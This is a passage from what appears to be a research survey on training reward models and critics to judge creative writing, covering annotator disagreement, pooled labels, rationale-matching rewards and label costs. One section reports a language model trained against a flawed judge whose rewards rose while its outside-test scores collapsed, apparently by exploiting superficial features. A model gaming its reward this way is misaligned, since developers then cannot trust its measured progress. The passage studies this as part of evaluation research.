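| Disagreed about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Some strongly preferred each response | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner at least as often on the most divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. A developer who saw only its verdicts couldn't tell which pairs had divided people.

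### Alternatives to a majority label

One alternative is to predict how far readers' opinions spread. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ (here a measure of spread, not the function above). Readers' rewards for the response then follow a bell curve, and so does the difference between two responses:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

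The model includes a correlation ρ because a reader who likes one of two similar texts will probably like the other. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie. The model learns to match the share of annotators who chose each answer.

Suppose stories A and B have mean rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 66% of readers will prefer A and 3% will prefer B, with the rest undecided. If the means stay the same but both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 54% for A and 32% for B.

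This model picked the response that annotators preferred as often as an ordinary reward model did, about 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. It was better than ordinary reward models at finding pairs that divided annotators. Given one divisive pair and one they agreed on, it rated the divisive pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicted the full distribution of scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, where guessing gives 50%. The improvement is modest, and a developer who used such a model to send divisive stories to human readers would miss many of them.

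Another option is to model each reader separately. *JudgeProfile*'s formula could do this with one set of weights per reader, and the paper cites earlier work in which Movva and colleagues learned weights for individual annotators. Such a model could predict that one editor will choose story A and another will choose B. But it needs enough labels from each person, and Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements.

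Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) also used simulated readers in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. A language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and scored 2,000 chatbot answers. The researchers trained a small model to predict those scores from the ratings of ten specialised judges. It explained 69.5% of the variation in the characters' average score, but only 57.5% when each answer's score came from one character chosen at random. Separate models for individual characters explained from 44% of the variation for the child to 69% for a student. An average is easier to predict because individual quirks cancel out, which helps explain why pooled labels appeal to developers, but that doesn't make it a better guide to what the child would enjoy.

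Finally, a developer can accept more than one rating as valid. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, because one person may find several ratings reasonable and a form that allows only one answer hides this. Suppose readers are asked whether story A is moving. Half would accept only "yes", 20% would accept only "no", and 30% would accept either. If those who would accept either choose at random, the form records 65% "yes" and 35% "no". It would record the same result if 65% of readers accepted only "yes" and 35% only "no". The paper proves that no number of ratings can distinguish these cases unless the form includes a clearly defined option for readers who accept both.

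Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding such an option or asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In this example, 80% of readers would accept "yes" and 50% would accept "no", and a judge should match both figures. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse in use than those chosen by Guerdan and colleagues' method. In an earlier version of the study, which compared eight judges of toxicity, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, while the new method ranked Mistral Small first.

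These results depend partly on assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated a range of possibilities for people, but they measured the judges directly. When judges assessed the fluency of summaries, the chance that one that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%. Two judges with the same view of a text can therefore give different forced answers, and a developer may mistake this for a difference in quality.

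### When scores and comparisons conflict

Even the format of the question can change which text people seem to prefer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to score single responses from 1 to 7 and separately asked people to compare the same responses in pairs. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Chance would produce about 33% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.11.

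Most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods named opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is still about a third of the pairs for which both named a winner. The researchers collected the scores and comparisons independently, so some of the conflict may be between different people rather than within one person's judgments. In one example, the annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored each response separately marked the denser one down for its density and for ignoring the instructions.

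The format also affected what the reward models learned. Bansal and colleagues trained one on scores and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then compared the picks with a reference model's responses. Picks from the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, picks from the model trained on scores won 39.2%, and random picks won 33.9%. When people scored the responses separately, both models improved on random picks by four to five points, and the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A developer who trains a judge on pairwise votes and tests it on editors' scores may therefore be measuring the disagreement between the two formats as well as the judge's quality.

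### Is pooled taste a sound target?

The argument for pooling labels is that careful readers converge, so averaging their labels removes noise and leaves a shared standard. *Beyond Correctness* relies on this argument when it describes its pairs as isolating "genuine stylistic preference". But its benchmark includes only pairs on which most annotators agreed, so it can't show how often readers converge on ordinary pairs.

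The copy-editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues offer better evidence for both sides. They often marked the same passages as faulty, and most of their early disagreements were about terminology and how much to mark. After three rounds of discussion, they also agreed fairly well on whether a text had certain faults. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.75 for factual errors, 0.55 for thin content and 0.51 for incoherence, but only 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for repetitive or formulaic structure. Their agreement on whether the whole text was "slop" was between 0.07 and 0.21, even on a measure that allows for how unevenly they used the label.

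One argument against pooling is that it treats a minority taste as a mistake. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examined which features of a story predicted each reader's preferences and sorted the readers into two groups. The sorting method always produces the number of groups it is set to find, but the groups' priorities were stable and clearly different across several datasets. In a dataset that included writing students, readers were split more evenly between the groups, so literary training doesn't seem to lead everyone to one standard. The paper concludes that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

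The two positions are easier to reconcile for faults than for preferences. If nine editors in ten mark the same repeated explanation in story B, a grader trained on their pooled marks learns something that nearly all of them accept. If six in ten prefer story A because it leaves the list unexplained, a grader trained on the majority verdict learns to penalise explanations that the other four enjoyed. Learning a single taste may be acceptable for a magazine with one editor, who sets the standard and can supply the labels. A service that recommends stories to many readers has no such reason to choose one taste. It would do better to keep each reader's labels separate from the start, because nobody can recover them from a majority vote.

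## Do critics trained on human critiques give better reasons?

Critics usually give better reasons when training rewards them for matching people's reasons than when it rewards only correct verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from general chatbot answers, which often have faults that anyone can check. The measured gain over an untrained model is small on creative writing. On general answers, the best prompted judges still give better reasons than the small critics researchers have trained.

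### Human critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI described an early critic of this kind in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They collected tens of thousands of critiques, corrections and related judgments from people and fine-tuned language models to imitate them. The critiques were of summaries, each covering one aspect of a short story, encyclopedia entry or web page. In one example, the passage is about a king named Steve from the video game Minecraft. A model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and a person criticized it for not mentioning the video game.

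People who searched the summaries for flaws found about 50% more when they could read the model's critiques. Some summaries contained flaws that people had planted to mislead readers, and the critiques helped people find 50% more of those too. The study compared them with people working unaided, so it shows that the critiques were useful, but not that a trained critic is better than a prompted one. Readers can also check a flaw like the missing video game against the original passage, which they can't do with flat prose or a sentimental ending.

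Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognise flawed answers. A model could apparently judge an answer correctly without being able to give the reason.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also give a reason that has nothing to do with why people made the same choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who froze during a presentation. One reply sympathises and gives some advice in a bulleted list, and the other explains the role of the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the first reply, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. Similarly, a judge could choose story A of the shopping-list pair for its short paragraphs, even though readers had admired its restraint.

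Judges often choose the right answer but give flawed reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested judges on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared chatbot answers and explained their preferences in writing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model from the RM-R1 family. Correct answers to mathematical problems rarely came with bad reasoning, because they are much harder to guess.

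Lai and colleagues call this problem "spurious correctness" and measured it for more judges on the same dataset.

| Judge | Kind | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Prompted | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Prompted | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | Prompted | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
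| Qwen3 14B | Trained on verdicts and reasons (R-Align) | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| RRM 32B | Trained on verdicts | 74.7% | 59.0% |

All six judges have similar accuracy, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would miss the large differences in their reasons. Training Qwen3 14B on verdicts alone made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. The same training barely changed the reasons of the smaller Qwen3 8B. Training on both verdicts and reasons helped both models, but GPT-5 and Claude still gave the wrong reason less than half as often as the best trained critic.

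These figures depend heavily on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which merged several people's comments on each pair into one reference explanation and then checked whether each judge's critique matched it. Gemini's rate of wrong reasons was 5.6%, the lowest of any model tested, which may be partly because it had written the references. When people repeated the matching on 53 critiques, their results mostly agreed with Gemini's (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but this didn't test the references.

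The references are also a poor guide to taste. When the human annotators disagreed, Gemini was instructed to favor those who had found an objective error over those who expressed a preference about tone or style. A judge that gave a real stylistic reason could therefore fail the test.

A judge's wrong reasons can harm a model trained on its verdicts, even when those verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues trained one copy of a language model with RRM's verdicts as rewards and another with those of the untrained Qwen3 14B. Both copies' rewards rose steadily, but the first copy's scores on outside tests collapsed while the second's kept improving. RRM probably rewarded superficial changes, much as a judge with a length bias does, but the two judges also differ in other ways.

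In a wider comparison, models tended to perform better when they were trained against judges that more often got both the verdict and the reason right (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation was 0.37 when only the verdict was counted. The comparison covered only a handful of judges, and half of the outside tests were in mathematics, science or code.

### Counting the reasons that match

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a finer measure called rationale consistency in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. GPT-5 splits people's written explanation of a preference into separate reasons. The judge lists five reasons, and another language model scores how well each one matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count only once, so one vague remark can't match several human reasons. The score is the total of the best matches divided by the number of human reasons. If people gave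 four reasons and the judge fully matched two and half-matched a third, it would score 2.5 / 4, or 0.63.

In one example, two chatbots each wrote a set of short advertisements for a game called Tips. People preferred the second set because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, although the second also had a fault. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the second set too. o3 matched three of the four human reasons, while o3-mini matched none and praised the emojis. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 overall.

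The measure can also serve as a training reward. The critic lists its reasons in order of importance, and the reward is higher when those that match people's come early:

reward = v × (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

Here v is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the precision is the share of the critic's reasons so far that match a human reason. Suppose people gave four reasons and the critic lists three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the two matching reasons came first, the reward would be 0.5.

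When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They trained the main version on HelpSteer3 and tested it on that dataset and on 207 pairs of creative texts annotated by different people.

| Training | Rationale consistency, general answers | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
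| Verdicts and human reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on human reasons brought the critic close to the best prompted models on general answers. On creative writing, it improved on the untrained model by only 0.014, which could easily be noise in a test of this size. It had a larger lead over the critic trained on verdicts alone, because that training had made the critic's reasons much worse. The main benefit of the human reasons for creative writing was therefore to prevent that damage.

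The critic trained only on verdicts learned to pick a winner and praise it. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. "Story A is beautifully written" would count as such a reason. Adding human reasons to the reward cut the share to less than 0.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, labelled the reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used each critic to train a writing model. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, the model trained with the reasons-based critic scored 69%, and the other scored 62%. They suggest this is because creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that only a careful critic checks. If so, some of the gain came from following instructions rather than from better taste.

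The creative-writing test also leaves out many differences of taste, because the researchers started with 350 examples and dropped those on which the three annotators disagreed. For the general answers, GPT-5 was instructed to keep concrete reasons and discard generic subjective statements. This removes empty praise, but it could also remove a remark such as "the ending left me cold", which an editor might consider the most important reason.

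### Working with few human critiques

Most preference datasets record only which text people chose, so each method needs a way to train on pairs without human critiques. For these pairs, R-Align shows Gemini 3 Pro which response people preferred and prompts it to explain why. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks the preferred response and a second model judges that its reasoning matches Gemini's, and 0 otherwise. Much of R-Align's training therefore relies on Gemini's guesses at people's reasons.

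RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, uses the original human critiques where they exist. A language model extracts the main arguments from the human's critique and the critic's, and measures how much they overlap. The critic gets a reward of 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if the overlap is large enough, and no reward for a wrong choice.

The human critique matters here because language models are poor at judging a critique without one to compare it with. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and asked GPT-5 mini to do the same. It was right 49% of the time unaided, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. These are large differences, though they come from a small sample.

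The researchers first gave the bonus only for pairs that had human critiques. This worked worse than training on verdicts alone, perhaps because the critic was rewarded by two different standards. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs. They have to keep training MetaRM alongside the critic, because its predictions become less accurate as the critic's writing changes.

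The bonus helped much more on general answers than on stories. It raised a 7-billion-parameter critic's accuracy from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, but only from 65.4% to 65.8% on LitBench, a difference within sampling error. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 74.9% on LitBench, slightly below GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both scored about 76% with only a prompt.

All these methods give a critic no credit for good reasons if its verdict is "wrong". Wang, Wang and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, and that their critic became less accurate without it. The rule makes sense when one answer contains an error. But if 60% of readers prefer story A and 40% prefer story B, a critic that chooses B gets no credit even if it gives the same reasons as those 40%.

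### How EnGRICH uses a critique

A single bonus measures how good a critique was but doesn't show which points it missed. Li and colleagues' method, EnGRICH, keeps the points separate. It adds two helper models during training, and the finished critic works without them.

One helper, the rubric generator, reads the prompt and both texts and lists between one and five points that a good critique should cover. It learns to do this from human critiques, which a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, has first turned into lists of points. The other helper, the verifier, compares the critic's critique with the list. It marks each point as a match, as missing (which includes points only partly covered) or as incorrect. The marks are combined into a score called Keypoint-F1:

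Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of matches, u the number of missing points and e the number of incorrect ones.

Suppose the list for the two shopping-list stories has four points: story A's unexplained list suits its restraint, story B introduces the handwriting without preparation, story B explains the handwriting twice, and story B's ending is moving. The critic covers the first and last points correctly, omits the lack of preparation, and claims that story B never explains the handwriting. With two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, the score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. If the critic had left out the false claim, two points would be missing and the score would be 4 / 6, or 0.67. If it had instead identified the repeated explanation, the score would be 6 / 7, or 0.86.

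A critic therefore scores lower for being wrong than for saying nothing. But the formula counts only the points on the list, so a false claim about anything else, such as the characters' names, doesn't lower the score.

If the critic also chooses the story that people preferred, its reward is 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, or 1.29 for the first critique above. A correct verdict with a worthless critique still gets 1, and a wrong verdict gets 0, so the quality of the reasons affects the reward only when the verdict is right.

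The critic writes eight critiques of each pair, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If the critic chooses the wrong text in all eight, they all earn 0, so none is above average and the critic has nothing to learn from. In that case, EnGRICH shows the critic one of its failed critiques along with the list of points and the verifier's marks, but not the right answer. If the critic chooses correctly in its revised critique, that critique replaces the failed one, and the critic learns to write similar critiques without the hints.

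The rubric generator also keeps learning. A good list should score critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one, which can be checked even on pairs without human critiques. On pairs with human critiques, the list should also rank the correct critiques in the same order as the list made from the human critique does. This is how 12,000 human critiques can help train the critic on 48,000 other pairs.

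Those 12,000 critiques cover general requests, code, science and answers in several languages, and none came from LitBench. The 6,000 LitBench story pairs in the training data have only readers' votes, so when EnGRICH trains on a pair of stories, it extrapolates its list of points from what people criticised in chatbot answers.

### Accuracy on stories

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with other ways of training the same two models. The table shows how often each critic chose the text that people preferred on LitBench and on WQ-Arena, the chatbot part of the Writing Quality Benchmark.

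| Training | Qwen3 4B, LitBench | Qwen3 4B, WQ-Arena | Gemma 3 12B, LitBench | Gemma 3 12B, WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 55.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 56.6% | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| Preferring its own correct judgments (DPO) | 64.3% | 57.0% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 63.3% | 56.1% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| RM-NLHF | 63.8% | 57.0% | 67.2% | 61.5% |
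| EnGRICH | 65.7% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Both models became worse at judging LitBench stories after training to imitate human critiques. These versions were trained on only the 12,000 HelpSteer3 examples and none of the LitBench pairs, so the result shows that imitating critiques of chatbot answers is poor preparation for judging fiction. It isn't a fair test of imitation as a way to learn about stories.

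EnGRICH was the most accurate method in every column, but its lead on LitBench was small. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no human critiques, because the model learns from its own correct and incorrect judgments. On the larger model, DPO came within 0.3 points of EnGRICH on LitBench, a difference well within sampling error. EnGRICH's lead on WQ-Arena was clearer, at three to four points over the next-best method on both models.

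The gains also look modest next to the 78% that Fein and colleagues' scalar reward model reached using only readers' votes, although that model trained on about seven times as many LitBench pairs and on no other task. So a developer who only needs to predict which story readers will prefer has little reason to collect critiques before collecting more votes.

### Measuring the critiques

To measure the quality of the critiques themselves, Li and colleagues used two scores, both on HelpSteer3. One is the share of correct verdicts whose critique fails to match people's main arguments. The other measures how much the critic's claims overlap with the human reasons, counting only pairs that all the compared critics judged correctly. If the critic makes a claims, people gave h reasons, and the matches add up to M, then

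overlap = 2M / (a + h)

If a critic makes six claims, people give four reasons, and there are two full matches, the overlap is 4 / 10, or 0.4. Unlike Keypoint-F1, this score falls when a critic adds claims that people didn't make.

With Gemma 3 12B, the full method gave flawed reasons for 17% of its correct verdicts, compared with 26% without the reward for matching points. The average overlap with human critiques rose from 0.15 to 0.19. The critiques therefore improved, but most of what the critic wrote still didn't correspond closely to what people wrote.

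A critique can be good even if it overlaps little with the reference. Two editors can prefer the same story for entirely different but valid reasons. Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalise valid reasons, but they argue that this seldom happens because strong models mostly agree with the reference reasons. However, a language model wrote those references, so the agreement may show only that strong models reason alike.

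GPT-5.5 did the grading for both of Li and colleagues' scores. The training and test critiques also came from the same dataset, so EnGRICH may have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention as well as how to find faults. In a stronger test, editors would read critiques of stories without knowing which critic wrote each critique.

Another test of a critique is whether it helps someone improve the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two answers and a critique, and told it to write a better answer by following only the critique. Critiques from RM-NLHF led to correct solutions for 87.2% of programming problems, compared with 82.3% for critiques from a critic trained only on verdicts. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of other trained critics. But each critic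 also chose which two answers to revise, so part of EnGRICH's advantage may come from better choices.

Neither test included stories. Once a critic identifies a wrong line of code, a programmer can fix it and use software to confirm the fix. If a critic tells a writer that story B explains the handwriting twice, the writer can cut one explanation, but only readers can decide whether the cut improved the story.

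The quality of a critique matters even when a model revises its own work. Saunders and colleagues found that large models improved their summaries more with a critique than without one, but only when the researchers generated several critiques and kept the best. Small models didn't improve at all.

### Literary reviews written by machines

A cheaper option is to train a critic on reviews from other language models. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, did this with 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Language models reviewed each story on 14 aspects of creative writing, such as pacing, originality and character development, giving each aspect a score from 1 to 10 and a comment. Another model then merged the reviews into a final report.

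The reviews had problems before training began. The researchers discarded one of the three reviewers because 93% of its scores were 10s. The remaining two agreed only weakly on how the stories ranked. When another language model checked a sample of the merged comments against the stories, it found that 27% contained claims the story didn't support. A critic that learned to reproduce these comments perfectly would also repeat the unsupported claims.

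The researchers trained three small models to write the reports, with and without the original reviewers' reasoning as an intermediate step. The models completed practically every report without the reasoning, but only 86% to 91% with it. Most of the failures were loops in which the model repeated the same remark until it ran out of space. One model wrote the same sentence about a story's opening 703 times. Most loops began on a few criteria, especially pacing, for which the model had to list examples.

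On the 4,350 stories for which Qwen3 8B finished a report both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly raised agreement with the machine-written scores, by 0.04 on quadratic weighted kappa. Fein and colleagues found on LitBench that training a judge to reason first made it less accurate, though their models were predicting readers' votes. Liu and colleagues had no human ratings, so their results show how well a small model can imitate larger ones but not whether its reviews are good.

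### Does a critic give the same reasons twice?

The measures of critique quality described above compare each critique only with a reference, not with other critiques that the same critic wrote about the same pair of stories. A critic could score well on every measure and still give a writer different advice on each run.

Li and colleagues' training data gives some indirect evidence of how much critiques vary. To prepare for DPO, they had each untrained model judge every training pair eight times with sampling switched on, and kept the pairs it judged correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. These made up about 41% of the pairs for Qwen3 4B and 32% for Gemma 3 12B. When the choice changes, the argument for it usually has to change too, so the critiques must have varied at least this often. The finished critics run without sampling, which removes most of this variation.

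Switching sampling off can also make a model get stuck in a loop during long reviews. With sampling off, Liu and colleagues' reasoning version of Qwen3 8B got stuck on 29 of 200 stories. At temperature 1, it finished 25 of those 29 reviews but got stuck on five stories it had previously reviewed successfully. The higher temperature reduced failures overall but slightly lowered agreement with the reference scores.

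Even a good critic may give different reasons on different runs. It might fault story B on one run for introducing the handwriting without preparation and on the next for explaining it twice. The verdict would be the same, and both criticisms would be fair and useful to a writer, but they wouldn't overlap. A critic that praised the handwriting scene on one run and called it contrived on the next would be a more serious problem. A test of repeat consistency would need to distinguish such contradictions from differences in emphasis.

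## What data and tests would a trained critic need?

A few hundred human labels can noticeably improve a prompted judge if they are used only to adjust how it weighs qualities it already detects. Retraining the model itself becomes worthwhile with thousands of clean labels. For fiction, no study described so far compares a prompted judge and a trained critic that were given the same human data, so a developer would have to run that trial to find out which is better.

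### Clean labels and plentiful labels

LitBench's filters discard most of the available pairs. To check whether the filtering was worth the lost data, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model (1 billion parameters) as a scalar reward model on differently filtered versions of the Reddit data.

| Training pairs | Filters | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| 395,000 | At least ten votes per story and a clear winner | Levelled off at about 65% |
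| 1.03 million | A clear winner, posted after the loser | Levelled off at about 70% |
| 43,827 | All of these, plus balanced lengths and limits on story length | Higher than both |

The largest set is more than twenty times the size of the cleaned one, but extra pairs make up for errors in the labels only if those errors are random. If readers had picked the wrong story by accident in a fifth of pairs, the better story would still have won most of the time, and a model could have learned the difference from enough examples. The advantage of early posts isn't random, so a model trained without the posting-time rule learns to favour whatever early posts have in common, perhaps signs of quick writing. The model trained on 1.03 million pairs had a similar problem with length, strongly preferring the longer story in most cases.

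This experiment probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because the researchers filtered the test pairs by the same rules. A preference for long stories can't help a model on a test with balanced lengths. The two larger sets also differ in size and in the minimum number of votes, so the five-point gap between them doesn't measure the posting-time rule alone.

Computing is a minor expense by comparison. On a machine with eight A40 GPUs, training took about three hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and up to a day for an 8-billion-parameter model.

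### What a few hundred labels can do

The formula in *JudgeProfile* that predicts a judge's choices from 87 attribute comparisons can also be fitted to outside labels. The judge still compares the texts on each attribute, but the weights come from the labels. *JudgeProfile* calls this reweighting and compares it with fine-tuning the judge on the same labels, using either 256 labels from each of 17 data sources (4,352 in total) or all 35,156. The last column shows a third method, which used the full set to find the six attributes that mattered most and listed them as criteria in the judge's prompt.

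| Judge | Untrained | Fine-tuned, 256 per source | Reweighted, 256 per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels | Six criteria in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% | 68.1% |

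With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them less accurate. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. This is probably because reweighting learns only 87 weights and a constant for each source, so it needs few labels but soon stops benefiting from more. In a separate test with nine judges and three sources, the gains from reweighting flattened after 128 to 256 labels.

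The drawback of reweighting is that comparing two texts on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls to the judge. A version with six attributes takes 12 calls and came within 1.4 points of the full version, but the researchers needed all the labels to choose those six.

Labels helped most where the audience's priorities differed from the judge's. With the full set of labels, reweighting raised accuracy by an average of 9 points across 21 judges on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. On HelpSteer2, where paid annotators rated chatbot answers, the average gain was close to zero. None of the 17 sources consists of stories, but SHP's labels, like LitBench's, come from Reddit votes. Some of the gain on SHP may likewise reflect Reddit users' habits more than the quality of the text.

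Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also leave the judge unchanged and train something small on top of it. The judge writes an explanation and a score as usual. A regression model then predicts the human score from both:

predicted score = w · φ(e) + v × b + c

Here φ(e) is a list of numbers that represents the explanation, b is the judge's score, and training sets the weights w and v and the constant c. If w and c are zero and v is 1, the prediction equals the judge's score, so in principle the method can do at least as well as the judge.

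On summaries rated from 1 to 7, 859 human scores cut the mean squared error of Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge, from 6.35 to 2.63. Fine-tuning it further on the same scores cut the error only to 3.62. Although the error fell to 2.63 with the first approach, the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.317 to 0.323. A correlation of 0.32 explains about 10% of the variation in human scores, so a judge that gave every summary the average human score would have had an error of at most about 2.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the judge's scale, and the judge became little better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

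A version that compares pairs of answers gave mixed results. On pairs where the worse answer had a planted error, it used 680 labels to raise Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%, while fine-tuning reached 72.3%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the rankings, it used 8,390 labels and did not improve on the untrained judge's 71.0%, while fine-tuning reached 77.0%. As in *JudgeProfile*, the lighter method did relatively better with fewer labels. It also trained in about a tenth of the time. But it can't be more repeatable than the judge it relies on, because a different explanation on the second run changes the predicted score.

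### How many critiques?

Li and colleagues trained their critic, EnGRICH, on the same 60,000 preference labels each time, plus lists of points drawn from 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Overall accuracy and critique quality both improved with more critiques, and some of the gain appeared with only 3,000.

The human critiques mainly improved the helper model that lists what a good critique should cover. The helper model that checks critiques against that list was about as accurate with no human critiques as with 12,000. A developer with a small budget could therefore prompt an ordinary model to do the checking and use the human critiques to teach the critic what to look for.

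A further experiment shows how much the results on stories depended on extending the critiques to pairs that had none. When Li and colleagues rewarded matching points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma critic scored 66.6% on LitBench, the same as with no reward for reasons. When they also used generated lists of points on the other 48,000 pairs, which include all the stories, it scored 69.6%. The smaller Qwen critic showed the same pattern, but its one-point gain is within sampling error. Critiques of chatbot answers evidently did little to improve the critic's judgment of fiction until the helper used them to generate points about stories. Human critiques of stories might help more directly, but the experiment didn't include any.

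### What a label, an edit and a critique teach

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, so it can't show whether a reader disliked story B's handwriting scene or its length. Large numbers of labels can often separate the two reasons.

An expert edit shows where a text is weak and what an editor would write instead. If an editor cuts story B's second explanation of the handwriting, the two versions are otherwise identical, so a model that compares them can learn only from the cut. Training on edits therefore needs few examples, and 1,000 edited paragraphs were enough for the Writing Quality Reward Model. But a model learns little about premise or structure from edits, because editors rarely change them. Having editors revise human drafts as well as machine-written ones would reduce the risk that the model learns to detect machine prose.

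A critique can address anything in a story, including what is missing, and it gives reasons. However, readers mention only some of their reasons, and those may not be the ones that decided their choice.

Adding a short critique to a preference label for a pair of stories only about doubles the label's cost, because the reader already has to read both stories. LitBench stories average 550 words, so reading a pair at 250 words a minute and choosing one takes about four and a half minutes. If writing a critique takes another five minutes, 100 hours of work yields about 1,330 labels or 630 labels with critiques. If an edit takes half an hour, the same time yields 200 edits, and editors would probably charge more per hour. These timings are rough guesses. For short chatbot answers, a critique would increase the cost of a label by a much larger proportion, because the answers take less time to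 read.

Each record should include an anonymous code that identifies the reader, so that developers can later test the critic on readers whose data it wasn't trained on.

### Why existing comparisons don't settle the question

The most common flaw is that the trained model learns from data like the test while the prompted judge gets little or none. LitBench trained its reward models on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test, but used only 500 pairs to choose a prompt for its judges. Fein and colleagues also tried software that rewrites prompts automatically, but it made the judges worse. In the last column of the *JudgeProfile* table, criteria chosen with the help of labels added 1.2 to 3.0 points, which suggests what such judges may be missing. By comparison, LitBench's best trained models led its best prompted judge by five points.

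Many comparisons also change both the base model and the training method. If an 8-billion-parameter reward model beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the result is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. Li and colleagues avoid this by training every method on the same base models, but they gave their prompted judge no examples, so their results don't show how well a judge prompted with examples would do.

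Running each comparison only once also hides inconsistent verdicts. Fein and colleagues took one verdict per pair from their generative reward models, at temperature zero and with the stories in random order. That is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to show whether a verdict would change on a second run or if the order of the stories were swapped.

Reported results can also hide how much accuracy varies when a critic is retrained. Li and colleagues report one accuracy figure per method, without the spread across retrained copies. EnGRICH's 0.3-point lead over DPO on LitBench, with Gemma as the base model, could easily disappear or reverse with another random seed. Sahoo and colleagues took more care, averaging their results over ten random training sets.

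If each pair has only one human label, we can't tell whether a judge that disagrees with it made a mistake or the reader had unusual taste. LitBench combines readers' votes, but the combined votes don't show how divided the readers were.

### A fair trial

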